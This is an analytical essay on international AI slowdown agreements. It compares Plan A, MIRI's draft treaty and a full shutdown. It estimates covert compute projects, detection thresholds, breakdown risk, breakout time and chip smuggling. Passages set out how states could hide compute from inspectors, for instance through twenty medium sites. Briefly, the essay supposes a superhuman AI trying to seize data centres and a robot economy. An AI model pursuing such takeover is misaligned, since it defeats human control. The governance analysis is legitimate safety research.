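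The first row's label must be wrong. If 67% of algorithmic progress were safe under total transparency and only 14% under strict secrecy, publishing everything would protect secrets better than hiding them. The totals work only if the first row shows the share that gets out:

Total transparency: 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × (100% − 90%) = 33.5% + 5% = 38.5%

Filtered transparency: 0.5 × 47% + 0.5 × (100% − 99%) = 23.5% + 0.5% = 24%

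Algorithmic security: 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × (100% − 99.9%) = 7% + 0.05% ≈ 7%

The row for weights is correctly labelled, so each sum should use the share that isn't defended. Weights are a proxy for compute here because a covert project that stole a trained model would get the benefit of all the computing that went into it without owning the chips.

With the first row read literally, the totals would be 21.5%, 27% and 43%, and an analyst would conclude that secrecy helps cheats.

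Nearly all the diffusion comes from algorithms, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that training compute and algorithms each supply half of progress. With that split, total transparency would give covert projects 38%. The figure would be 21% if training compute supplied 80% of progress, and 56% if algorithms did. The inputs are estimates from the co-author and the plan's supplement on transparency, and nobody has measured them.

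The last row gives the reason for accepting the higher diffusion. The team wants outside experts to see how companies train their models, partly so regulators can write sensible rules and partly so nobody can secretly build an AI that is loyal to one person. The co-author would give up several years of slowdown to get better decisions of this kind.

### More chips, fewer new algorithms

Most proposals for a pause limit compute, but Plan A lets the world's stock of chips grow and tries to hold back new algorithms instead, for three reasons.

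Governments can guard chips, but any covert project can use a published algorithm, and publication can't be undone. Progress from larger training runs therefore leaves a covert project further behind than the same amount of progress from better algorithms. Extra compute also helps with safety, because governments with chips to spare can require AIs to reason in readable text, which may take more compute than reasoning in a form only machines can follow.

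Transparency is supposed to help slow algorithmic progress, since a company has less reason to invest in a discovery it must share with competitors. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post reported that Dean, asked about this on a podcast, conceded that the slowdown would have to come mainly from regulators.

Another commenter doubted that governments could control algorithmic progress. He imagined an Indian company whose new model seems slightly smarter than its published methods explain. American regulators hear about it in emails from academics, along with complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time they have talked to their Indian counterparts, companies elsewhere have copied the technique, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The commenter thought such regulation would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most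 and would favour whoever was most willing to bend the rules. He was far more confident that governments could control chips and chip factories.

The story is made up, but it identifies the right weakness, which is that "no new paradigms", unlike a ceiling on chips, has no number that inspectors can check. If he is right, more than half of progress will come from algorithms, and the 38% is too low.

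Other critics want tighter secrecy. One expects researchers to eventually publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware can run a superhuman AI. This critic would make spreading such knowledge a crime and station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Someone else in the same thread pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm and could run it in secret. Keeping it from the public would stop lone actors, but not the two governments that the deal is mainly meant to bind.

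Growing the stock of chips also has drawbacks. A hidden project of 500,000 H100e is 0.25% of a world stock of 200 million but 0.025% of two billion, so as the stock grows, inspectors must account for a larger share of it to rule out a project of the same size. Compute growth also shortens the response window in Gan's game, and the chips will still exist if the deal ends.

### When the deal breaks down

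In a supplement on the decline of the deal, another co-author estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown collapses or seriously weakens within its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be 6.7% a year, for a cumulative risk of 29% over five years and 82% over twenty-five.

Astral Codex Ten offers two precedents. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow limited nuclear weapons for decades until Russia's war in Ukraine, with a suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted about two years. These precedents are consistent with a 50% risk of breakdown over ten years, but also with 30% or 80%.

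The risk need not be constant either. The scenario has reliable lie detectors by 2037. They make agreements "more stable than ever, because it's so hard to cheat", according to a passage quoted in the review *plan a by ai 2040*. In the launch thread, an author put the chance of such detectors at about two thirds in a world that has paused at expert-level AI, and said that little in that part of the scenario matters to whether Plan A is a good idea. But another reply in the thread cites the detectors, along with other new verification technology, as grounds for confidence that no covert project would remain by 2040, though it adds that inspectors would probably find a project of that size anyway. Without the detectors, the deal would be less secure than the scenario suggests, especially towards the end.

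Breakdown is dangerous mainly because of the chips the world has built by then. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that countries returning to a race might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had without the deal. By Gan's square-root rule, that would speed research up by a factor of three to ten. An 18-month takeoff would then last two to six months, leaving researchers little time to notice something going wrong. The team calls the extra chips "dry tinder". In the accounting formula, they are a reason to put PF above P0, and the second co-author agrees that a breakdown could easily leave more risk than if nobody had slowed down.

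Plan A would remedy this by making the growth reversible. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres from the other, but if one tried to seize the other's chips, the owner would destroy them before leaving. Both countries would then fall back on agreed reserves that preserve the balance of power from before the deal. The co-author fears that putting the data centres further from the rival, where they would be easier to defend, would make a war over them more likely and their destruction less likely.

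A commenter pointed out that Mongolia's grid has a capacity of only about 2 gigawatts, roughly twice what one recent training run needed. An author replied that the builders would put up new power stations along with the data centres. That would solve the electricity problem. A harder problem is that a government must destroy some of the most valuable property in the world just when it expects a race to begin, so both it and its rival would be tempted to delay.

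Even if the destruction works, it restores only the old number of chips. Everyone would still have ten years of published algorithms, and many more companies would know how to use them. One commenter said that before a collapse Anthropic might build superintelligence, but afterward dozens of laboratories might. No author answered that point in the thread. The spread is deliberate, because the team wants to keep any one company or government from controlling the most powerful AI. But after a breakdown, more developers would be competing, and more parties would have to agree to any new deal. The alignment research done before the collapse, with help from expert-level AI, might still bring PF below P0.

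Some critics think the design of the deal makes a breakdown more likely. A consultant the team paid to criticise the scenario argued that both governments will fear AI's domestic effects well before superintelligence, because it could upset the balance between political parties in the United States and the Communist Party's control in China. He expects this fear to make them cautious without a treaty, and thinks an agreement built on existing national laws would last longer than one negotiated from the top. Kokotajlo has moved some way towards this view. Rodriguez and Cox report that he now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

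Another objection, from a commenter, was that Plan A would enrich ordinary citizens but reduce the power of Xi Jinping and his circle, and that the scenario treats "China" as one actor while describing American interests in detail. The reply was that without a deal these leaders would lose the race, which could cost them their power or their lives. That is a good reason to sign, but it becomes weaker as the deal goes on, because the plan lets China catch up with the frontier, which leaves its government with less to fear from a new race.

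The co-author who gave the 20% and cited the 50% says the two risks aren't directly comparable. He rates the typical outcome after a breakdown as about 1.3 times as good as the outcome after a covert project succeeds. That isn't enough to offset the higher likelihood of a breakdown, so he considers breakdown the bigger danger and thinks people underrate it. The two events also overlap, since discovery of a covert project is an obvious way for the deal to end.

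### Would a full shutdown be safer?

The main alternative is Plan S, an international shutdown of frontier AI development that some supporters hope would last 25 years or more. The same co-author sees the 50% chance of breakdown as a reason against Plan S, because a shutdown that ends early leaves the world without the expert-level AI that Plan A would have used for safety research. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a shutdown would have about an 18% chance of lasting 25 years.

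Plan S might also make a small covert project more dangerous. In the AI Futures Project's launch thread, one author compared how a project with 100,000 hidden chips would fare under each plan. If each chip is about as powerful as an H100, that is 0.05% of 200 million. By the square-root rule, the project would need over 30 years to match one year of progress at racing speed, so by 2040 it would have made about a third of that progress. Under Plan A it would be far behind, since everyone would already have expert-level AI. Under Plan S it would have the most advanced AI in the world, because the open frontier would not have moved since 2030. The author imagined the project a few years away from automating AI research while diplomats were still arguing about how to restart development safely.

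The critic who trusted governments with chips proposed a stronger shutdown, in which governments would destroy a large part of the existing AI chips, the factories and the machines that make them, and disperse the engineers. He thought rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate again if the deal broke down. China's experience gives some support to the lower end of that range. Another commenter noted that China has been trying to build the most advanced type of chipmaking machine since about 2019 and was aiming for working chips in 2028, even with help from former engineers from the Dutch company that makes such machines. A country that had only dismantled its factories might rebuild faster.

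He wasn't very worried about the 100,000 chips either. He said governments frightened enough to blow up their own factories probably wouldn't attempt a covert project. If one did, he gave espionage a better than 70% chance of finding the project, and he expected some country to bomb it once it was found. Even a successful project would produce a clever AI in a world with few computers or robots for it to use, whereas under Plan A the same AI could try to take over enormous data centres and an economy full of robots.

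Another commenter replied to him that fear alone doesn't prevent cheating. If two governments think AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a lower ceiling, but each can still gain an advantage by secretly going a little above it. He answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when it isn't in their narrow interest, and the other commenter said that was a different argument from fear. In Gan's game, the reply holds only while a lone secret advance carries less than about a 34% risk of catastrophe. Above that level, fear of the technology is enough to prevent cheating.

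A commenter also warned that if chip factories and research continue through the Plan S shutdown, the world will accumulate chips without using them for safety, and the eventual takeoff could be fast enough to make the whole attempt harmful. The commenter would rather reduce the number of chips and ban research into better ones. Hidden stocks might then shrink too, as machines fail and more insiders disclose them, and development could eventually restart with too few chips to proceed quickly.

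The author who raised the 100,000-chip project said a shutdown that dismantled the chip supply chain might be at least as good as Plan A. The choice depends heavily on what the extra time would achieve. The critic expects the world to become more peaceful and democratic over the next hundred years and would happily wait. AI 2040 mostly expects alignment to need the help of very capable AIs, which a shutdown never produces.

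### What the 95% covers

The second co-author also gave his chances of a "great future" in three cases.

| Case | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, well executed, on the path the scenario describes | 95% |
| Ten years of uniform slowdown through strict compute caps, with no exception for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

By these numbers, a crude slowdown adds 30 percentage points and doing it well adds another 45, so the quality of a slowdown matters more than having one. The co-author says that risk falls with the amount of relevant safety work and the willingness to accept less efficient AI for the sake of safety. He expects five years spent well to do more than ten spent badly. He also thinks a slowdown that comes too early or is badly run can do net harm, by using up political support and leaving more compute for a later race.

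None of this can be converted directly into the value of a pause. A future can fall short of great without being a catastrophe, for instance if a small group ends up in control but most people live comfortably.

Does the 95% already allow for covert projects and breakdown? The co-author doesn't say so outright, but his other numbers make it very unlikely. Suppose the 95% did include a 50% chance of breakdown, and that every deal which held led to a great future. Then deals that failed would still need a 90% chance of a great future to bring the average up to 95%:

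0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 90% = 95%

The same person gives a world with no slowdown only 20%, and says that a breakdown could be worse. The 50% also covers deals that weaken without collapsing, but the failures would have to be very mild to average 90%. Adding the 20% risk from covert projects raises the required average further, unless those projects succeed only where the deal was already failing.

So the 95% is almost certainly for a deal that lasts the full ten years and goes as planned, which makes q equal to 1, as it was for Bostrom's planner. The 50% is for a uniform slowdown that also lasts ten years, but the 20% has no such condition. Plan A's 75-point advantage over the 20% therefore applies only if the deal holds.

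Kokotajlo is more pessimistic about the same plan. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens, which leaves at most 85% for a great future, and he compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He may be counting versions of the plan that governments carry out badly or abandon, or he may think alignment is harder.

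## How large a hidden project could escape detection

Plan A's median of 0.5% is one person's judgment of how much compute a competent state could divert. Other researchers have asked how small a site must be for inspectors to probably miss it. The larger the site inspectors could miss, the less time other governments would have to respond.

### A limit of sixteen chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three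 times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Owners would have to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) and accept monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to that of a well-funded university lab.

An H100 running at half its peak speed in a low-precision number format performs about 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate they reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Someone with an unregistered cluster of this size could therefore do a little unmonitored training but would need a long time to train an illegal model.

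The schedule for finding existing clusters follows the same logic. Authorities would register sites above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. Each deadline falls at about the time when a cluster at the bottom of its size band could finish an illegal run. (The treaty text itself gives governments only 120 days to register everything. The two-year schedule, which is in an appendix, looks more realistic for the smallest clusters.)

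Scher and colleagues expect trouble from countries that stay outside the agreement and from covert state-backed projects inside it. They think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet but could appear as governments realise what is at stake. They give no probability that anyone will attempt a covert project, and say it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work. They also foresee leaders having to choose between tolerating the risk of a covert project and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

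A member that suspects another can request an inspection at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But each inspection needs the consensus of the agreement's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. As the agreement is written, either of them could veto an inspection of its own territory. In practice, the two countries that matter most would have to rely on their intelligence agencies and the threat of leaving the agreement to check each other.

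### Why the draft also restricts research

A limit on chips gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. To maintain the same assurance, inspectors would have to reduce the minimum size of the clusters they monitor at the same rate. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues don't think anyone should monitor those.

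Progress is also less steady than the average implies. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that might give inspectors little warning. A method unlike today's might also need so few specialised chips that monitoring them would miss it.

The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. Some evidence suggests that chip limits alone would leave much of this research possible. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and the hardware their developers used, and finds that a cap of 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. The MIRI draft leaves a cluster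 twice that size unregistered.

A research ban is hard to verify because inspectors have to keep track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Intelligence agencies could plausibly follow a group that size. Scher and colleagues expect the agencies to notice a large secret effort, but concede that a smaller one might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. The ban is thus hardest to enforce against small projects, which chip monitoring is also most likely to miss.

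### Detection by size

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), from the Existential Risk Observatory, divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored facility, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the size of project that matters shrinks. The table compares their judgments with those in the MIRI draft.

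| Site size (H100e) | Power draw | Time to an illegal training run | Scher and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | under 3 hours | Easy to find | Hard to conceal, but inspectors can't fully rule one out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy | Mostly detectable if nobody is hiding it; inspectors can't rule out a hidden one |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Unclear | Much harder to detect, even if nobody is hiding it |
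| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size | Nothing distinctive from outside |

A hidden project is hard to find partly because there are so many innocent sites it could be mistaken for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses draw similar amounts of power. Twenty inspections a year can confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but they are too few to search that many sites.

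These judgments rest on little evidence, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study, in which software that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed every one below it, of which the sample contained only four. Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers with public images, but Koopmanschap and Barten say they have under-investigated active concealment, which is the case that matters for a covert project.

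### A million chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten also use production figures to estimate a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, and they use the remainder, on the order of a million chips, as their limit.

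They call the units "chips" and don't say whether they mean physical chips or H100e. The difference could be large. If the missing million are physical chips with half an H100's performance on average, they amount to 500,000 H100e, and if they have three times its performance, they amount to 3 million. (Both averages are invented.)

The limit of one million chips is also a judgment. The tracing itself supports only a looser limit of 4.5 million, and that assumes that chips with known owners are not part of a covert project. Epoch AI has matched just 15% of the chips, about 3 million, to particular facilities. For the rest, purchase records show who bought the chips but not where they are or what they are used for. The limit is therefore more convincing for a private group than for a state, which may have a claim on chips that its own companies bought openly.

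A million chips is much too high an estimate for a likely project, though. Most chips without a recorded owner presumably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has asked about their chips, and no single organisation controls them all.

A million is 5% of 20.2 million, ten times Plan A's median share of 0.5%. The two figures are compatible because 5% is the share researchers can't account for using public records, before any government has started looking, while 0.5% is the share a competent state might keep hidden from a government enforcing a deal. If the 20.2 million are H100e, 0.5% of them is about 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealment at that size is difficult but not impossible. It is also the low end of the 100,000 to 1 million H100s that Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already taken into China.

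The hidden stock of chips, whatever its size, should stop growing once an agreement starts, provided that inspectors track every new chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about this because so few companies can make the chips. With no new supply, the hidden stock would shrink as its chips failed. Each year of delay before an agreement adds another year of unmonitored sales to the stock that inspectors must later find.

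### Many tiny sites or a few medium ones

Several small clusters can work together on one model, so limiting the size of each cluster doesn't by itself limit the size of the project. The MIRI draft always banned combining clusters in this way, but its original definition of a registrable cluster counted only computing speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concluded that this definition left a loophole. The current draft also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in sixteen H100s.

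According to the post, the change nearly doubles the cost of evasion and requires five times as many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), published the following month, also finds a fivefold increase in sites but puts the added cost at only about 50% for a model trained with 10^25 operations. The extra money would hardly deter a government, but the extra sites are a stronger deterrent because each one needs equipment, premises and people who might talk. According to MIRI, the project would need tens of thousands of sites and would be "highly unlikely" to stay secret.

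If sites escape notice independently of one another, multiplying their number by five raises the probability of keeping them all secret to the fifth power, so an 80% chance would fall to 33%. With 10,000 sites, each would need a 99.993% chance of escaping notice for the project to have a 50% chance of hiding them all.

That is a strong argument against an evader who keeps every site below the registration limit, but a state that is already breaking the treaty has no reason to respect the limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024) worry about a middle range, where 20 sites of 5,000 H100s do the work of one site of 100,000. They think a state could probably hide each site if it had the chips, and that it would accept a 30% cost penalty. Each site would draw about 6 MW, below the level at which the satellite study succeeded.

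For a project with twenty sites to have a 50% chance of staying completely hidden, each site needs only a 96.6% chance of escaping detection. Nobody has published an estimate of the actual chance per site. The calculation also assumes that each site's chance is independent of the others, which is doubtful because one informed defector could expose the whole network and one effective security service could protect all of it. Even so, MIRI's confidence about tens of thousands of tiny sites doesn't apply to twenty medium ones.

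### Confidence in finding undeclared sites

Scher and Thiergart write that worrying data centres "will not necessarily be detectable with high reliability" by searching for buildings, which is partly why they prefer to track chips from the factory. The MIRI draft, which has the same lead author as their report, proposes both methods. Koopmanschap and Barten take their division of the problem from that draft, which partly explains why the three works broadly agree.

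*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a more independent assessment, most of whose authors work at RAND, an American research organisation. It considers agreements about the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, and separates the goal of checking declared data centres from that of proving that no state has a hidden one. It proposes six layers of verification. Three use technology on or near the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It treats satellite images only as a supplement.

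Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident that others are complying, but they expect cheats to be able to get around the chip-based layers until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people are available sooner, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear and say that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination if they fail for different reasons. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a project (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would expose it would be seven in eight. But whistleblowers and interviews both depend on the staff, so a project with a small and loyal workforce could evade both.

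Experts disagree even about verifying declared sites. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that estimates of how long it would take to develop hardware that lets rival states check each other range from two years to "total impossibility".

None of these works gives a probability that inspectors would find a covert project of a given size, or an average time to find one. Gan's agreement game needs a detection rate, because the time to detection determines whether a government in the game cheats. A judgment that inspectors can "mostly" detect sites of 10,000 H100e doesn't show whether they would take three months or three years.

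### How the ceiling affects breakout time

How quickly inspectors must find a hidden project depends partly on the pause's limit on AI capability. A higher limit shortens the *breakout time* from permitted to dangerous AI, because less progress remains and the permitted AI is better at helping to build its successor. The essay *AI Breakout Time* argues that going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous AI takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. A model that is harmless in itself may therefore be too advanced to permit, because it would leave inspectors too little time.

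Gan's model of the takeoff gives a sense of the size of this effect. In it, research becomes ten times as productive as the capability index F rises from 0 to 1. If productivity grows by a constant percentage with each step up the index, it is proportional to 10^F, and each small step takes time proportional to 10^(−F). Adding up the steps from a ceiling c to 1, for a project whose compute never grows, gives

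breakout time ∝ 10^(−c) − 0.1

The table applies this to a covert project with 0.5% of the research compute the leader has at the start of the takeoff. The last column uses Gan's square-root rule.

| Ceiling on the index | Breakout time, as a share of the time from 0 | Breakout time for the 0.5% project | Reduction in hidden compute needed to keep the breakout time at 37 years |
|---|---|---|---|
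| 0 | 100% | 37 years | none |
| 0.25 | 51% | 19 years | 4-fold |
| 0.5 | 24% | 9 years | 17-fold |
| 0.75 | 9% | 3 years | 130-fold |

The number of years depends on Gan's illustrative assumptions about the takeoff and on the project learning nothing from outside. The pattern is more reliable. Moving the ceiling halfway up the index removes about three quarters of the breakout time, and inspectors would have to catch projects 17 times smaller to make up for that. They couldn't do so if they can reliably find projects with 10,000 H100e but not 1,000.

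The essay suggests that negotiators could instead permit a stronger model and fewer chips. Under the square-root rule, halving the chips available to a cheater lengthens the breakout time by only 41%, which doesn't offset even a rise in the ceiling from 0 to 0.25.

Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle existing chips and chip factories, which might give a decade or more of warning. They decided against it because they think monitoring is feasible and want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Their draft gives no target for breakout time, so it is hard to tell how much warning they gave up.

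### Shrinking targets and slow projects

Even a well-chosen ceiling becomes harder to enforce as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a limit on training works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the limit stay harmless. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 100,000 H100e to train today would take about 11,000 in two years, 1,200 in four and 140 in six. Training it would move from the easiest row of the detection table to the hardest before a ten-year deal ended.

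The rate at which compute requirements fall is uncertain. A post that MIRI published in December 2025 argued that "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what a leading model can already do, might be 60-fold a year. At that rate, a project that needed 100,000 H100e would need about 1,700 after one year and fewer than 30 after two. A 60-fold rate is probably too high for a covert project trying to surpass a frozen frontier, because it has no stronger model to imitate. The rate may be about right for a country still well below the frontier.

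Better chips have a similar effect. Scher and Thiergart report that computing performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. After five years at that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100e today would hold about 100,000 and be no easier to detect. The MIRI draft's ban on chip research and its tracking of new chips are meant to prevent this, but they can't undo improvements made before they take effect.

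Plan A gives the main reply, which is that a small project advances slowly. If half of the world's 20.2 million chips do AI research, the square-root rule implies that a project with 10,000 chips would take 32 years to match one year of progress at racing speed, and a project with all of the million missing chips would take about 3 years. The sites that inspectors are most likely to miss would therefore be the least dangerous, unless a state ran many of them together.

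One forum commenter thought the 16-chip limit was needlessly strict. The commenter calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of the time, and that 64 would need about 50 years even with algorithms ten times as efficient. Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. The choice makes little difference to detection, since inspectors would struggle to find a cluster of either size.

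Small projects may also benefit less from better algorithms than the threefold figure implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the adoption of the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as training runs get larger, so a developer confined to small runs would have gained less from them. If future advances also favor large runs, a pause that stops those runs also slows the fall in the amount of compute a hidden project needs.

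This fits with the finding that half of past innovations needed no more than 8 H100s. A small group can discover an idea with little compute and still lack the compute to take advantage of it. The danger is that the idea reaches a larger project, which is a reason to restrict the research even when the people doing it could never build a dangerous model themselves. In a related argument, MIRI says that research in countries outside the agreement might eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but that this would take a state with little compute "many years".

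A covert project's slowness offers less protection during a pause than it would in a race. Scher and Thiergart expect that in a race, the developers with the most compute would stay ahead as algorithms improve for everyone. In a pause, a covert project only has to reach a dangerous level before the agreement ends or inspectors find it, and if the pause lasts several decades, even the slower projects could do so.

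## How much compute and know-how lies outside an agreement

A pause would bind only its members, even if inspectors found every covert project. What outsiders could do during the pause depends on the chips they own, the chips they can still get, and how much they can learn from the members' models. The closest thing to a measured case is a narrower restriction, the US ban on selling its most advanced AI chips to China. The ban has been in place since October 2022, and smugglers have been getting around it.

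### Smuggling past the export controls

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations that should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China.

The first estimate starts with allegations of missing chips in indictments and press investigations. These cover almost 300,000 H100e, and two cases make up about nine tenths of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seems to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Epoch AI scaled the total down for false or overstated allegations and up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median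 of 530,000 H100e.

The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it uses 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and assumes about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. This gives a median of 700,000 smuggled chips.

Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two results. Averaging makes the combined range narrower than either original, which is reasonable if their errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, since both calculations rely on investigative reporting and some cases appear in both, so the uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

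Estimates of smuggling depend most on the share that comes to light. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, and at 10% the same allegations imply eight times as much smuggling as at 80%. Nobody has observed this share, and the 25% draws on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. The 25% also can't be used as the detection rate in Gan's agreement game, because it has no time limit and counts a smuggling ring as detected even if prosecutors expose it two years late.

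Trade statistics provide a partial check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. That is plausible for one route, though some of these chips may be the ones missing from Megaspeed.

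### A third of China's compute, under 2% of the world's

The median of 660,000 H100e is about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 (just under 2 million H100e) and 3% of the world's (about 22 million).

The world total has grown a great deal since then. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that some 60 very large data centres accounted for 12 million H100e in July 2026, or roughly 27% of deployed compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, which may be too high because some of the 60 were still under construction. Growing the 22 million at the rate Epoch AI has measured gives about 37 million for the same month. If the total was 40 million, the 660,000 smuggled H100e were 1.7% of it, with a range of 0.7% to 4%. (These shares leave out anything smuggled in 2026.)

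Even 1.7% is more than three times the 0.5% that a co-author of Plan A expects a competent Chinese project to divert. The two numbers are compatible because many separate buyers hold the smuggled chips, presumably for ordinary business, and a Chinese government that had signed a deal would have to help find them. But these chips reached China without an honest sales record, so they are among the hardest for inspectors to account for when an agreement starts.

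### The outside share under three memberships

According to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added between 2022 and June 2026 went to the United States, 10% to China and 18% to all other countries. Most of the world's AI chips are recent, so each country's share of the total stock should be roughly the same. By this estimate, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, which is between the older estimates of five and nine times.

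| Members | Share of compute outside | Amount, if the world has 40 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 28% | 11.2 million |
| The United States and its allies | 10% to 28% | 4 million to 11.2 million |
| The United States and China | 18% | 7.2 million |

The range in the second row depends on which countries count as allies. The outside share falls to 10% only if every country except China joins. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that democracies work together on computing power in order to pull ahead, and a coalition formed for that purpose might not want to pause.

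An agreement with China leaves more compute outside than an agreement with everybody else, but it could still be safer, since many governments share the remaining 18% and none of them is close behind the leader. American law could probably also cover part of that 18% by binding the American companies that own it, provided they don't relocate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The United States hosts about the same share, and other American companies own more compute, so some American-owned chips must be abroad.

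National shares also don't show who uses the chips. Chinese customers can generally rent computing power in other countries without breaking American rules, and Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate. A Chinese company that trains a model in a Malaysian data centre uses compute counted in the 18%, not in China's 10%. If the United States paused alone, Chinese developers could use more than China's own chips.

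China's share also depends on whether one counts chips or compute. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of its compute, because many of its chips are weaker models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that H100e ratings are based on a chip's theoretical peak speed, which real workloads don't always reach.

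### One large project or a national total

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a country needs only one laboratory with enough compute to match the leader, so national totals are the wrong measure. It projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, but China can give one laboratory a large share of its chips. The paper judged that China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training runs at the time, and perhaps clusters several times that size later.

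By late 2026 China had not visibly concentrated compute on the scale of the American leaders. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100e. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) puts this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e. If China holds 10% of 40 million H100e, it would need nearly a third of its national stock to match Colossus 2. This is physically possible, but it would take compute away from almost everything else Chinese companies do with AI.

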